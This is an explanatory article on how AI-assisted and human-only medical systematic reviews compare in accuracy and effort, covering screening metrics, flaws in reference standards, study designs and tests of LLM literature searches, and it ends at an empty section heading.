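# AI-assisted and human-only evidence reviews in medicine: what comparative studies have found about accuracy and effort

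## How medical evidence reviews are made and how AI is used in them

A systematic review is a study of other studies. Reviewers search for all the research on a question by a stated method, select studies by fixed criteria and combine the results. Doctors, drug regulators and the panels that write treatment guidelines rely on these reviews because any single trial can be small or badly run, and because someone who picks which trials to cite can find support for almost any conclusion. Much of the method comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes health reviews and a handbook on how to make them. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), the handbook's opening chapter, names bias as the main problem with gathering studies ad hoc.

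People have traditionally done this work by reading, and a typical medical review takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. The slowness of this process has led to interest in large language models (LLMs), AI models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini that have learned from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. In an AI-assisted review, an LLM does part of the work and people check its work or make the decisions. A human-only review uses no LLM, though the team may use ordinary software. The two kinds of review are hard to compare as wholes because a review consists of a series of quite different tasks.

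### From question to pooled result

A review team first splits its question into parts, usually Population, Intervention, Comparison and Outcome (PICO). Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M library, told The New Republic about students who want to look at acupuncture for nausea caused by chemotherapy. For that question, the parts might be people receiving chemotherapy, acupuncture, sham acupuncture, and a nausea score. The team uses these parts to write eligibility criteria, the rules a study must meet to be included. It records the criteria in a protocol before looking at the studies, because people who already know which trials had favorable results could write the criteria to include those trials.

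The team then turns the question into long strings of search terms and runs them in several databases. Cochrane's rule, according to Lasserson and colleagues, is to capture as many eligible studies as possible, whatever their language or publication status. The search can return thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. A record is one search result, typically a title, an abstract and the publication details.

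Screening, or deciding which of these to keep, happens in two passes. Reviewers first read only the titles and abstracts, excluding what clearly does not fit (such as acupuncture for back pain) and keeping anything doubtful. They then get the full articles for those that remain and apply every criterion. If a trial measured nausea but reported it in an unusable form, the standards in Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* still require the team to include it, because leaving it out could bias the review. One trial may also appear as a conference abstract, a main article and a follow-up paper. Cochrane counts these as one study, so a method that finds all three reports has found one study.

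In data extraction, reviewers copy facts and results from each included study into a structured form. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, break a single outcome into five elements: what the trial measured (such as nausea), with what instrument (a 0-to-10 scale), in what metric (change since the start), how the researchers summarised it (a mean for each group) and when they measured it (day five). Two reviewers can each copy a correct number and still disagree if one takes the result from day three and the other from day five. Reviewers also have to calculate some numbers. If a trial gives the standard error of a group's mean but not the standard deviation, the reviewer multiplies the standard error by the square root of the group's size, so a standard error of 0.4 in 64 patients becomes a standard deviation of 3.2.

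Risk-of-bias assessment involves more judgement than copying. The reviewer considers how far a study's design and conduct could have distorted its result. Cochrane's tool for randomised trials covers five areas: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, outcome measurement, and selective reporting of results. For each area, the reviewer records what happened in the trial, sometimes with a quotation from the article, and then rates the risk.

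The last step is synthesis. If the studies are similar enough, the team pools them in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of their results. In the common inverse-variance method, each study's weight is one divided by its squared standard error, so a trial with half the standard error of another counts four times as much. If the studies are too different to pool, the team describes the results in words. Either way, the team finishes by rating how certain the evidence is.

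### Missed studies, and why two people do the same work

When screening abstracts, rejecting a relevant study is a worse mistake than keeping an irrelevant one. The rejected study is usually lost because nobody rereads the rejects, while an irrelevant one takes someone only a few minutes to rule out from the full article. The missed studies may also not be random. Foster points out that much acupuncture research comes from China, and a method that tends to miss Chinese-language trials could bias the pooled result without anyone noticing.

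This is a rule of thumb. Missing one tiny trial out of forty barely changes a weighted average, but missing the only large trial, or the only one that recorded harms, can change the review's conclusion. A method that keeps nearly every study saves reviewers almost no work.

Reviewers also duplicate much of their work to avoid mistakes. Cochrane will not publish a review by one person. Its standards require at least two people to decide independently which studies to include, and the team must agree in advance on how to resolve disagreements (typically by discussion, then by asking a third person if needed). For the first screening of titles and abstracts, a second person is desirable but not mandatory. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data but only recommends this for study characteristics, where errors do less harm.

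Having two people screen each abstract can reduce the risk of missing a relevant study. Flemyng (2025) and twelve co-authors, in a joint position statement on AI from Cochrane and three other evidence-synthesis organisations, cite an estimated 13% risk that a person screening abstracts alone will exclude a relevant study. If two people each missed 13% of relevant records independently, and a record went forward whenever either of them kept it, the pair would miss only 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7%. Real pairs will do worse because both people can misjudge the same badly written abstract. The benefit also shrinks if the second person sees the first one's decision and relies on it, which could also happen when the first decision comes from a machine.

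### What goes into an LLM and what comes out

Screening software existed before LLMs. Most of the earlier tools are classifiers, programs that learn from reviewers' decisions without using the review's written criteria. With some, a reviewer screens a first batch, the program learns which words and patterns went with "keep" and which with "reject", and it then scores the remaining records. Others learn once, from a large set of past decisions, and then do one narrow task. For example, *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews* describes a model that learned from Cochrane data to identify randomised trials.

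Reviewers give an LLM a prompt containing the criteria in plain text and the abstract to judge, and the model can return an answer before anyone has screened any records. In the test set *SESR-Eval* (2025), which comes from software engineering but has a format that would suit medicine equally well, each prompt combines a review's inclusion and exclusion criteria with one title and abstract. The model returns a yes or no, a probability and a rating for each criterion, and judges the paper's overall relevance. A prompt with no worked examples is "zero-shot", and one with a few is "few-shot". In *AISysRev*, Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of prompt into a screening tool where users type in their criteria and can then screen by hand with the model's results in view.

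Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the probability into a decision. A low cut-off keeps more of the relevant studies but also more of the irrelevant ones.

LLMs are used similarly at the other steps. For full-text screening, the model gets the whole article instead of the abstract. For extraction, it gets the article and an empty form, and returns the form filled in, ideally with the passage each value came from. For risk of bias, it gets the article and the assessment tool's questions, and returns a rating with reasons. For searching, it can turn a question into a draft search string. Elicit and SciSpace take a typed question and return a summary of the research with sources, though Foster warns that such tools do not have access to all the databases. An LLM can also draft the text of the synthesis, but Thomas and Hair write that "Summarisation is not synthesis" in *Introducing Responsible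 AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, their slides on a set of guidance papers for the field. A fluent summary of ten abstracts involves no weighting of trials and no check for bias.

Classifiers and LLMs make different kinds of errors. A classifier must be trained on people's decisions and will reproduce their habits, good and bad. An LLM can return a value that appears nowhere in the article, and a small change in the prompt's wording can change its answer.

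The two types can overlap, though, because a language model can also learn from reviewers' decisions. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) further trained a small LLM on the decisions people had made in one large review.

### Where the AI sits

The same mistake by a model, such as wrongly rejecting a relevant trial, can be nearly harmless or quite dangerous depending on where the model is used in the review process.

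If the model wrongly rejects a relevant trial, that trial is lost in an AI-only workflow, where no person checks individual decisions. It is also lost if the AI screens first and people read only what it kept, because even two reviewers at that stage can correct only the records the model wrongly kept. *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials* calls this second workflow stepwise screening and contrasts it with having the machine and one reviewer screen all the records in parallel.

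In the parallel arrangement, the AI is a second reader alongside a person. If the AI wrongly excludes a trial, the person may well have kept it, and their disagreement prompts another look. Flemyng and co-authors suggest this role for rapid reviews, where one person would otherwise screen alone. The drawback is that a person still has to read every abstract.

In AI ranking, the software lists the records most likely to be relevant first, and the reviewer makes every decision. A badly ranked trial appears near the end of the list, where a reviewer who reads every record will still find it. But ranking reduces reading mainly when the reviewer stops early, so the risk of missing a relevant trial depends on the rule for when to stop.

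For data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment, it is natural to have AI write a draft and a person check it against the article. The checker can verify a number in the draft fairly easily, but noticing an omission, such as a second nausea measurement, requires reading the article about as closely as if there were no draft. Checkers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when it is wrong.

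Cochrane allows any of this, according to its *Right tool, right job*, provided that reviewers remain responsible for the work, can show that the AI will not compromise the work's rigour, report using it, and keep it under human oversight. Thomas and Hair distinguish two kinds of oversight. Validation means showing that a tool performs well enough for the particular review, for instance through a study within a review, which tests methods inside a real review. Verification means having people check that the outputs are correct. They ask for validation when AI does screening, extraction or quality assessment, and for human verification when it drafts text or translates a search from one database's format to another's.

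### Recall, specificity, precision and accuracy

Suppose the acupuncture search returns 5,000 records, of which 50 are relevant. A tool keeps 950 of them, including 47 of the 50.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 47 | 903 | 950 |
| Rejected | 3 | 4,047 | 4,050 |
| Total | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

Recall, which medical papers often call sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that the method finds. Here it finds 47 of 50, or 94%, and misses three. With so few relevant records, each further miss would lower recall by two percentage points. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that the method rejects, here 4,047 of 4,950, or about 82%. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant, here 47 of 950, or about 5%.

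That precision is low but tolerable for a first pass. People now have 950 records to deal with instead of 5,000, a workload reduction of 81% measured in records, not hours. Precision is low mainly because relevant records are rare. If 500 of the 5,000 had been relevant, the same tool with the same recall and specificity would have had a precision of about 36%. Precision in one review is therefore a poor guide to precision in the next.

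Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In this example it is (47 + 4,047) / 5,000, or about 82%. A tool that rejected every record would be 99% accurate, because it would be right about the 4,950 irrelevant records and wrong about only the 50 relevant ones, but it would find no relevant records. In screening, accuracy is therefore almost useless unless recall is reported with it.

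*Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, 2026) lists two other scores that are common in this literature. The F1 score combines precision and recall, with equal weight, into one number between 0 and 1. Reviewers screening abstracts usually care more about recall, and the tool above scores only 0.09 because its precision is so low. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers, or between a person and a tool, after subtracting the agreement they would reach by chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. The tool scores about 0.08 because, with so many irrelevant records, chance alone would produce agreement on 80% of records. Readers cannot tell from either score that the tool found 47 of the 50 studies.

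In data extraction, the same terms apply to data items instead of records, so recall is the share of the data items in an article that the method finds.

These figures all depend on knowing which 50 records are relevant. The list of those records, called the reference standard, is treated as correct, but it usually comes from people who screened the same records and made some mistakes.

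## What counts as the right answer when AI and humans are compared

Researchers usually score an AI against a finished review, which serves as the reference standard. They give the AI the records that the review's authors screened and count how often it makes the same decisions. The authors' own recall is therefore 100% by definition, and if the AI keeps a relevant study that they overlooked, that counts as the AI's mistake.

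### Scoring AI against a human list

Suppose 100 of the records in a search are truly relevant. The human list includes 90 of them. The AI finds 95, of which 86 are on the human list.

| | On the human list | Not on the list | All relevant studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kept | 86 | 9 | 95 |
| AI rejected | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The AI's measured recall is 86 out of 90, or 95.6%, which is close to its true recall of 95%. The comparison with the human reviewers is misleading, though, because their measured recall is 100% and their true recall is 90%. The AI found five more relevant studies than they did, but it appears to have missed four and wrongly kept nine.

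The AI's score is nearly right here only because the AI found about the same share of the unlisted studies as of the listed ones. Another AI might find just 88 relevant studies, all of them on the human list, perhaps because it learned from the decisions of reviewers with the same habits as those who made the list. Its measured recall would be 97.8% and its true recall 88%, so a comparative study would rank it above the first AI, even though the first AI found more of the relevant studies.

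Human screeners can miss relevant studies that an LLM finds. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examines disagreements between people and LLMs in software-engineering reviews. In one case, both human screeners missed a relevant paper on time pressure and improvisation in a software team, while both LLMs kept it. The screeners changed their decision after seeing an LLM's reasons.

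Other "errors" are close calls. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, a 2025 test of an AI review platform called ISLaR, the platform's decision differed from the human decision on 29 of 160 abstracts. On six of these, the human reviewers had disagreed with each other and another researcher had made the final decision. A different researcher might have agreed with the AI on some of them.

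Most AI errors should not be explained away like this. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) cites work by Mäntylä and colleagues, who asked researchers who had written earlier reviews to screen new papers by hand, compare their decisions with an LLM's and work out why it had made errors. The LLM's mistakes were real, and its performance was modest.

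Even if the human reviewers make no mistakes, the AI's score depends on whether researchers compare its choices with the reviewers' list after abstract screening or with their shorter final list. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, a set of recommendations for testing LLM screening, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) reanalysed a 2024 test of ChatGPT-4 on two software-engineering reviews. At the stricter of two cut-offs, ChatGPT-4 had wrongly rejected 51 papers, but only six of them still counted as lost evidence after full-text screening.

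A partial remedy is to have new people screen the same records, so that humans can also score below 100%. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025) did this with a subset of records from Cochrane reviews. The researchers think the original reviewers' scores were probably inflated, because those reviewers' own decisions were used as the correct answers and because they began with ideas about which studies belonged. Another option is to report Cohen's kappa. Madeyski and colleagues point out that it suits a comparison of two fallible readers, but it does not show which of them was right.

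### How often people get it wrong

Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, re-examined 25 reviews that one US evidence centre carried out between 2010 and 2017. Pairs of reviewers had screened 139,467 records, and an abstract went on to full-text reading if either reviewer kept it. The researchers counted an error whenever a reviewer's decision on an abstract did not match the final list of included studies. By that measure, 10.76% of decisions were wrong (95% confidence interval 7.43% to 14.09%). The rate ranged from 5.76% in haematology to 21.11% in primary care.

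At most about a quarter of the errors were wrong rejections, so the 10.76% error rate does not mean that people missed one relevant study in ten. The final reviews included 5.48% of the records, and at least one of the two reviewers must have kept each of those. At most one of the two decisions about each included record was therefore a wrong rejection, which limits wrong rejections to about 2.7% of all decisions. The other errors were abstracts that someone kept and the team later ruled out. Screeners are supposed to keep anything doubtful, so much of the 10.76% comes from people following the method.

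The count also leaves out cases where both reviewers rejected a relevant study, because Wang and colleagues could not detect them. They point out that some errors come from badly written abstracts and are nobody's fault.

They conclude that an AI with error rates similar to people's is likely adequate and could work alongside a human as one of two screeners. Two of the authors worked at Evidence Partners, which makes DistillerSR, the software the reviewers had used. DistillerSR has its own automation features, so the conclusion suits the company, though the error count may be sound. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the data, because an AI could match the reviewers' 10.76% error rate while wrongly excluding far more relevant studies.

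*Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, a 2020 randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, is a better source on missed studies. The researchers recruited volunteers through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where people help to screen records. The 280 eligible volunteers came from 60 countries and received 100 abstracts each, with 159 volunteers working on a drug topic and 121 on a public health topic. They made 24,942 decisions, and about 12 people read each abstract.

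One person screening alone missed 13% of the relevant studies (sensitivity 86.6%, 95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%). Pairs missed about 3%, more than the 1.7% calculated in the previous section for two people whose mistakes are independent. Pairs also kept more irrelevant records (specificity 68.7%, compared with 79.2% for one person).

The volunteers may have been less skilled than a professional review team. The trial also shares a weakness with the AI studies, because its correct answers came from two published reviews. If those reviews had missed a relevant study, any volunteer who kept it would have been marked wrong.

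Other estimates vary a great deal:

- *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (2019) found four evaluations, covering 23 cases of one person screening alone. The median share of missed studies was 5%, with a range of 0% to 58%, according to a later paper from the same group, *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*.
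- *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* (2021) found three earlier studies in which individual reviewers' sensitivity ranged from 47% to 90%. Many of those reviewers were students. Pairs missed an estimated 0% to 1%.
- In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* (2026), a review that its authors keep up to date, Cochrane Crowd volunteers screened 10,198 records and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies, or 89%. Their training had included only five practice records.

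Missing some studies does not always change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one study in which screening by one person, with software ranking the records, left the conclusions unchanged. In another study, screening by one person substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases.

An AI that misses 8% of relevant studies would thus miss fewer than the average volunteer working alone in the crowd trial, but more than the average pair. Saying that AI is "as good as humans" therefore means little without saying how many humans. Madeyski and colleagues call for better data on what two competent reviewers miss, since nearly every AI test uses such a pair as its standard.

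### What each kind of study can show

Researchers compare AI with people in four main ways. In order from least to most informative, they score results against a published review, run a prospective comparison with blinded adjudicators, run a randomised user study, or carry out two whole reviews in parallel.

**Scoring against a published review** takes little work because the records and answers already exist, and a team can run a dozen models over the same records. The score measures how closely each model reproduces the review's list, so it cannot show that a model did better than the people who made the list. This design is also the most exposed to prompts that researchers tuned on the test records and to answers that were in the model's training data. Researchers can also easily pick a convenient topic, and developers can easily test their own tool.

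**In a prospective comparison**, people and AI work separately on a new review. Experts then judge the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. Gartlehner's group later did this for data extraction in six reviews. In the worked example, the experts would receive the nine relevant studies that only the AI kept and the four that only the people kept, along with any irrelevant records that only one side kept. If the experts judged them all correctly, the people would score 90 out of 99 and the AI 95 out of 99.

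The hundredth study, which both sides missed, would remain unknown. Reviewers can estimate how many such studies exist by first estimating the total. If people and AI miss studies independently, the total should be about the number found by one side times the number found by the other, divided by the number found by both. Here that is 90 × 95 / 86, or 99.4. If both tend to reject the same vague abstracts, this estimate will be too low.

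In a prospective test on a new review, the answers cannot be in the training data because they did not exist when the developers trained the model. But one review covers only one topic, and a developer who runs the test can choose a topic that suits the tool. Blinding also fails if the experts recognise the AI's style. Of the 29 papers on LLM screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined, nine were prospective.

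**A randomised user study** tests what happens when people use the AI, which is how most reviewers would work with it. Researchers randomly assign reviewers, or the articles they work on, to AI help or no AI help, then compare errors and time. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. The study can also show whether people catch the AI's mistakes or accept them.

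Researchers running a randomised trial still need a list of correct answers, so the problems with human lists remain. If they reuse articles from an old review, those answers may also have been in the AI's training data. Students doing a short exercise on one easy topic may behave differently from experienced reviewers partway through a long project. A developer's own staff may also give one group better instructions. Randomised trials of these tools are rare, and Harasgama found only one among 222 articles published up to early 2025.

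With **two parallel reviews**, one team answers a question with AI and another answers the same question without it. This is the most direct way to find out whether AI changes a review's conclusions. But whole reviews are expensive, so a study may have only one pair, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the AI from a difference in skill between the teams. One pair also covers only one topic, often chosen for convenience. If a review on the question has already been published, the model may have had access to it. A developer on the AI team may also put in more effort than an ordinary user would. A firm answer would require many pairs. Cochrane plans to test AI tools in about 15 review updates, according to Cochrane Canada's *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*.

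An easier way to study whole reviews is to compare published ones. In *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, Jay, Morgan and colleagues (2026) plan to match each AI-assisted review from 2023 to 2025 with two that report no AI use. They will score all of them on 13 items from AMSTAR 2, a checklist for the methods of a review, and expect to publish in mid-2027. Teams choose whether to use AI, so the groups may differ in other ways. Some reviews counted as human-only may also have used AI without reporting it, which would tend to make any difference look smaller. A review can also score well on the checklist despite missing a relevant trial.

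### How a test can flatter the AI

In *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* (2025), the researchers tuned their prompts after reading the relevant records that the models had wrongly rejected. They noticed that LLMs applied the criteria more strictly than people do at the abstract stage, so they relaxed the criteria in the prompts and ran the test again. Sensitivity and specificity were then both 0.98.

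Other teams could act on the observation about strictness. The 0.98 is less useful because the new prompts were based on mistakes from the same test. Even without that problem, the sensitivity estimate would be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.00.

AI can agree with experts less often on new material than on the material used to develop its prompts. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (2026), researchers refined their prompts on a few pilot trials until one LLM consistently agreed with experts, but accuracy on the validation set was only about 75%. Disagreement among experts may explain part of the gap, since people who use Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool often disagree with each other. Thomas and Hair recommend separate datasets for developing prompts and for evaluating them.

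Training data is a harder problem, because published reviews name the studies they included, and those answers may be in a model's training data. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (2025), most of the test records were older than the models' knowledge cut-off. Among the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined, only one retrospective study reported using data newer than its model. Researchers often cannot check whether a model was trained on a particular review, because most companies do not disclose their training data.

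Some evidence suggests that prior exposure to the test documents may have little effect on accuracy, at least for extraction. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) tested models on 60 news and media documents, 27 of them published after the training cut-off. Accuracy was higher on those 27 than on all 60, at 86.7% against 80.0% for GPT-5, 88.9% against 80.3% for Claude and 85.2% against 74.5% for Gemini. It should have been lower if prior exposure had helped.

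This is reassuring about one kind of exposure. A model trained on a news article still has to extract the right facts from it. The test did not cover whether a model trained on a review could simply reproduce its list of trials, and the sample of 27 documents was small.

The choice of topic can also mislead, because a tool's score on one topic is weak evidence of how it will score on another. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (2025) compared several LLMs using data from a single sepsis guideline, and the researchers doubt that the results carry over to other fields. Human error rates also vary by topic. Wang and colleagues measured a rate almost four times as high in primary care as in haematology.

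Finally, many tests are run by people with a stake in the result. Harasgama lists three main kinds of study in this literature, including those in which researchers build a new model and then evaluate it. Developers can get a flattering score without cheating, because whoever runs the test chooses the review, writes the prompt and decides when the test is over, and a person who knows the tool well is likely to choose conditions that suit it. Developers may also be slower to publish a bad result. Thomas and Hair ask for impartial evaluations, and for review authors to declare any financial or non-financial interest in a tool or in the organisations that own or fund it.

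### The 19-study review

*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of the early comparisons. The reviewers searched five databases on 17 January 2025. Working in pairs and without generative AI, they screened 3,071 records and included 19 peer-reviewed studies that compared generative AI with people. All but two of the studies were about health. The tools included ChatGPT and other GPT models, Claude, Bing AI and Perplexity, in versions from 2024 or earlier.

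| Task | Studies | What counts as an error | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 3 | Relevant studies missed | 68–96% | 91% |
| Title and abstract screening | 7 | Records wrongly kept or rejected | 8–71% | 34% |
| Full-text screening | 1 | Reports wrongly kept or rejected | 4–46% | not given |
| Both screening stages combined | 2 | Records wrongly kept or rejected | 1–21% | not given |
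| Data extraction | 5 | Items wrong | 4–31% | 14% |
| Risk-of-bias assessment | 3 | Judgements wrong | 10–56% | 27% |

The screening rows combine wrong exclusions, which lose relevant studies, with wrong inclusions, which add reading. Clark and colleagues also report the two separately. The tools' wrong inclusion rates ranged from 0% to 29% (median 10%), and their wrong exclusion rates from 1% to 83% (median 28%). The median tool therefore lost relevant studies at about twice the rate of a single volunteer in the crowd trial. In risk-of-bias assessment, the average error was 10% to 15% for randomised trials but 40% to 56% for observational studies, where researchers do not assign the treatment.

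To judge the studies themselves, the team adapted QUADAS-2, a tool for assessing studies of diagnostic tests. The analogy is that an AI sorts records into relevant and irrelevant much as a blood test sorts patients into sick and well. The adapted version has four parts:

- **Review selection:** whether the choice of reviews could have biased the result, and whether the findings apply to other kinds of review.
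- **AI conduct:** whether the way researchers ran or interpreted the AI test could have biased it, and whether an ordinary review team could use the tool effectively.
- **Human conduct:** the same two questions about the people's work.
- **Differences:** whether the AI and the people worked under different conditions that could have biased the comparison.

Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they selected reviews and how they ran the AI. Many used a single review or whichever reviews were easily available. Researchers often knew the right answers before they ran the AI, or changed the prompts to get the best performance. The findings may also not apply elsewhere, mainly because samples were small or topics were narrow.

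Tuned prompts and known answers make an AI look better than it is, so the error rates for those models may be too low, while mistakes in the human lists can make an AI look worse. Clark and colleagues also left out studies of partial tasks, such as extracting only a trial's population and outcomes, which they acknowledge may understate what AI can do.

They advise against using these tools for searching, and recommend using them for screening, extraction and risk-of-bias assessment only with caution and human oversight. They also recommend evaluating any tool before using it and repeating their review regularly, possibly every year. The paper discloses that three of the ten authors work on the Systematic Review Accelerator and the Evidence Review Accelerator, two sets of automation tools for reviews. It is hard to tell whether this interest would bias them for or against LLMs, which could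 compete with those tools or become part of them.

The age of the models in the 19 studies is a strong objection to the numbers, and Clark and colleagues name the speed of change as their main limitation. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) gives a sensitivity of 87.8% to 95.8% for AI-assisted screening, which means missing about 4% to 12% of relevant studies. Specificity ranges from 44.2% to 80.9%, so some of these methods still leave people with many irrelevant records. These figures come from different reviews and methods, so comparing them with the 28% median does not cleanly measure progress. In software engineering, *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* still found modest performance in tests that included Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both much newer than any model in the 19 studies.

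The objection is weaker against the criticism of study methods, because using a newer model does not correct a human list or separate the test records from those used for tuning. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026) reports that there is still no standard tool for judging such studies, and it also had to use a modified QUADAS-2 for ten of the 24 studies it assessed.

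## How many relevant studies AI searches find

If a review team's searches miss a study, the team cannot screen it or extract its data, and the meta-analysis leaves it out. Teams usually search several databases and check other sources, such as reference lists, to reduce this risk. Tests of AI screening do not measure how many studies a search misses, because they start from records that a search has already found.

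AI can be used in searching in three ways, which people often confuse. An LLM can write a query for an ordinary database to run. A search product such as Elicit or Consensus can take a question and return a list of papers. Or an LLM can read every record in part of a database, replacing a keyword filter. LLM-written queries and AI-generated lists have mostly found far fewer studies than librarians' searches, while reading every record has worked very well on one fairly easy task.

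### Queries written by an LLM

Librarians write searches as Boolean queries, which join terms with AND and OR. For the acupuncture question, a query might retrieve records with at least one word for chemotherapy and at least one for acupuncture. If the librarian forgets a synonym, the query misses every trial whose record uses only that word for the concept.

Klerings's *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche* reviewed the comparisons available up to August 2025. Human-written queries had a median recall (the share of relevant studies found) of 88% and a precision (the share of retrieved records that were relevant) of about 2%, so reviewers had to read about 50 records for each relevant one. When researchers asked a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude to write a query for a question, average recall was 4% to 32% in the older studies and 15% to 44% in the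 newer ones. In two pilot studies, models further trained on thousands of examples reached recall of 97% and 92%, but their precision was only 0.03% and 0.15%. At 0.03%, reviewers would have to read more than 3,000 records for each relevant one.

Anyone can read and rerun a finished query, but giving the same prompt to the same model often produced queries with very different recall. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that in a 2023 study, ChatGPT's queries had high precision but much lower recall than experts' queries. Two teams that later tried the same approach got worse results. The original researchers replied in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) that they had also regenerated malformed queries and asked ChatGPT to refine existing ones.

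LLMs may be more useful for checking queries. Klerings describes a test in which researchers planted errors in six search strategies. The models caught 75% to 93% of the errors, compared with 93% for human reviewers. But the models rarely produced a corrected query that would run. ChatGPT did so in two of the six cases, Claude in one and Gemini in none.

Librarians' searches also vary in how many of the relevant studies they find. For one review in *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies*, a 2026 study within several reviews, a conventional search of MEDLINE (a large medical database) found 58% of the relevant records. Two searches built with a word-frequency tool found 84% and 39% for the same review.

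A librarian normally runs a draft query, looks at the results and revises it. A model that only receives a question cannot do this, but newer AI agents can. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, the librarian Tay describes a set of instructions that has Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, try out terms and test draft queries in PubMed, the free US index of medical papers. Tay does not think this approach beats the best experts and gives no recall figures, so it is hard to say how much of the gap it closes.

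### Lists from chatbots

In the 19-study review, which covered tools from 2024 or earlier, AI searches found only 4% to 32% of the relevant studies. Newer chatbots find more. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues put questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews to three chatbots that could search the web (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026). They ran each prompt four times and compared the studies in each answer with those in the corresponding review.

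| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 63.1% | 37.0% | 17.3% |
| Studies per answer | 15.8 | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| Share of listed studies that Cochrane included | 64.6% | 52.3% | 69.0% |
| Overlap between repeated answers | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Much of the difference in recall comes from the length of the lists. The reviews included 22 studies on average, and a list of four can cover at most 18% of a review that size. Precision was far higher than a Boolean query's. It may have been higher than the table suggests, because about a quarter of the listed studies were on neither Cochrane's included nor its excluded list, and Liu and colleagues did not assess their relevance.

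The overlap score for two answers is the number of included studies listed in both, divided by the number listed in either. Two answers that each listed nine, with eight in common, would score 0.80. Someone who repeats a search with Gemini 3.1 Pro can therefore expect a noticeably different list. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, from October 2026, also found low consistency between users, and asking the tools for "additional" articles produced few new ones.

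Repeated searches also missed some studies in Liu and colleagues' test. The 720 answers together contained 328 of the 442 included studies, or 74%. The missing studies were typically smaller, with a median of 97 participants, compared with 195 for those found. Missing a few small trials matters most when all the trials are small, or when small and large trials have different results.

The chatbots could also have copied some answers. Liu and colleagues told them not to use reviews, but 11 of Claude's 240 answers referred to the Cochrane review that supplied the reference standard. However, the researchers used the ordinary chat mode, and the slower "deep research" modes might find more studies.

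### Elicit against published reviews

In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested Elicit Pro on four reviews in February and March 2025. They name GPT-3 as its underlying model but cite a 2023 product review, so Elicit may have been using a newer model. For each question, Elicit selected the 500 records it ranked most relevant, then screened them against criteria the researchers had adjusted to match the review.

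The reference standard was the review's own list of studies, plus any others that Elicit found and the researchers judged eligible with help from the review's authors. The human search could therefore score below 100%, unlike in most tests.

| Review | Eligible studies | In Elicit's 500 records | Left after Elicit's screening | In the published review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping harms | 58 | 27 (47%) | 16 (28%) | 56 (97%) |
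| Physical activity | 51 | 24 (47%) | 13 (25%) | 50 (98%) |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 40 (77%) | 36 (69%) | 48 (92%) |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 (53%) | 16 (36%) | 41 (91%) |

Lau and Golder report that Elicit's search and screening together had an average recall of 39.5%. The search alone averaged about 56%, which is still far too low for a systematic review.

The reported precision figures, 41.8% for Elicit and 7.55% for the reviews, are not comparable because Elicit's was calculated after screening and the reviews' before it. Before screening, Elicit's precision was 5% to 8%, which was higher than the human search's precision for physical activity and breast reconstruction but lower for vaping and fertility treatment.

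Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the published reviews had missed. Four were fertility trials in neither MEDLINE nor Embase, another large medical database. This is a good reason to run an AI search in addition to a conventional one.

The test's weaknesses are that it covered only four reviews and that Golder had written two of them. Elicit did worst on those two, though both covered broad public health questions, which may be harder to search. Elicit also did not show the full query behind its 500 records, so nobody else could repeat the search exactly. Klerings cites a study in which the same Elicit prompt gave different results.

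### The 95% result

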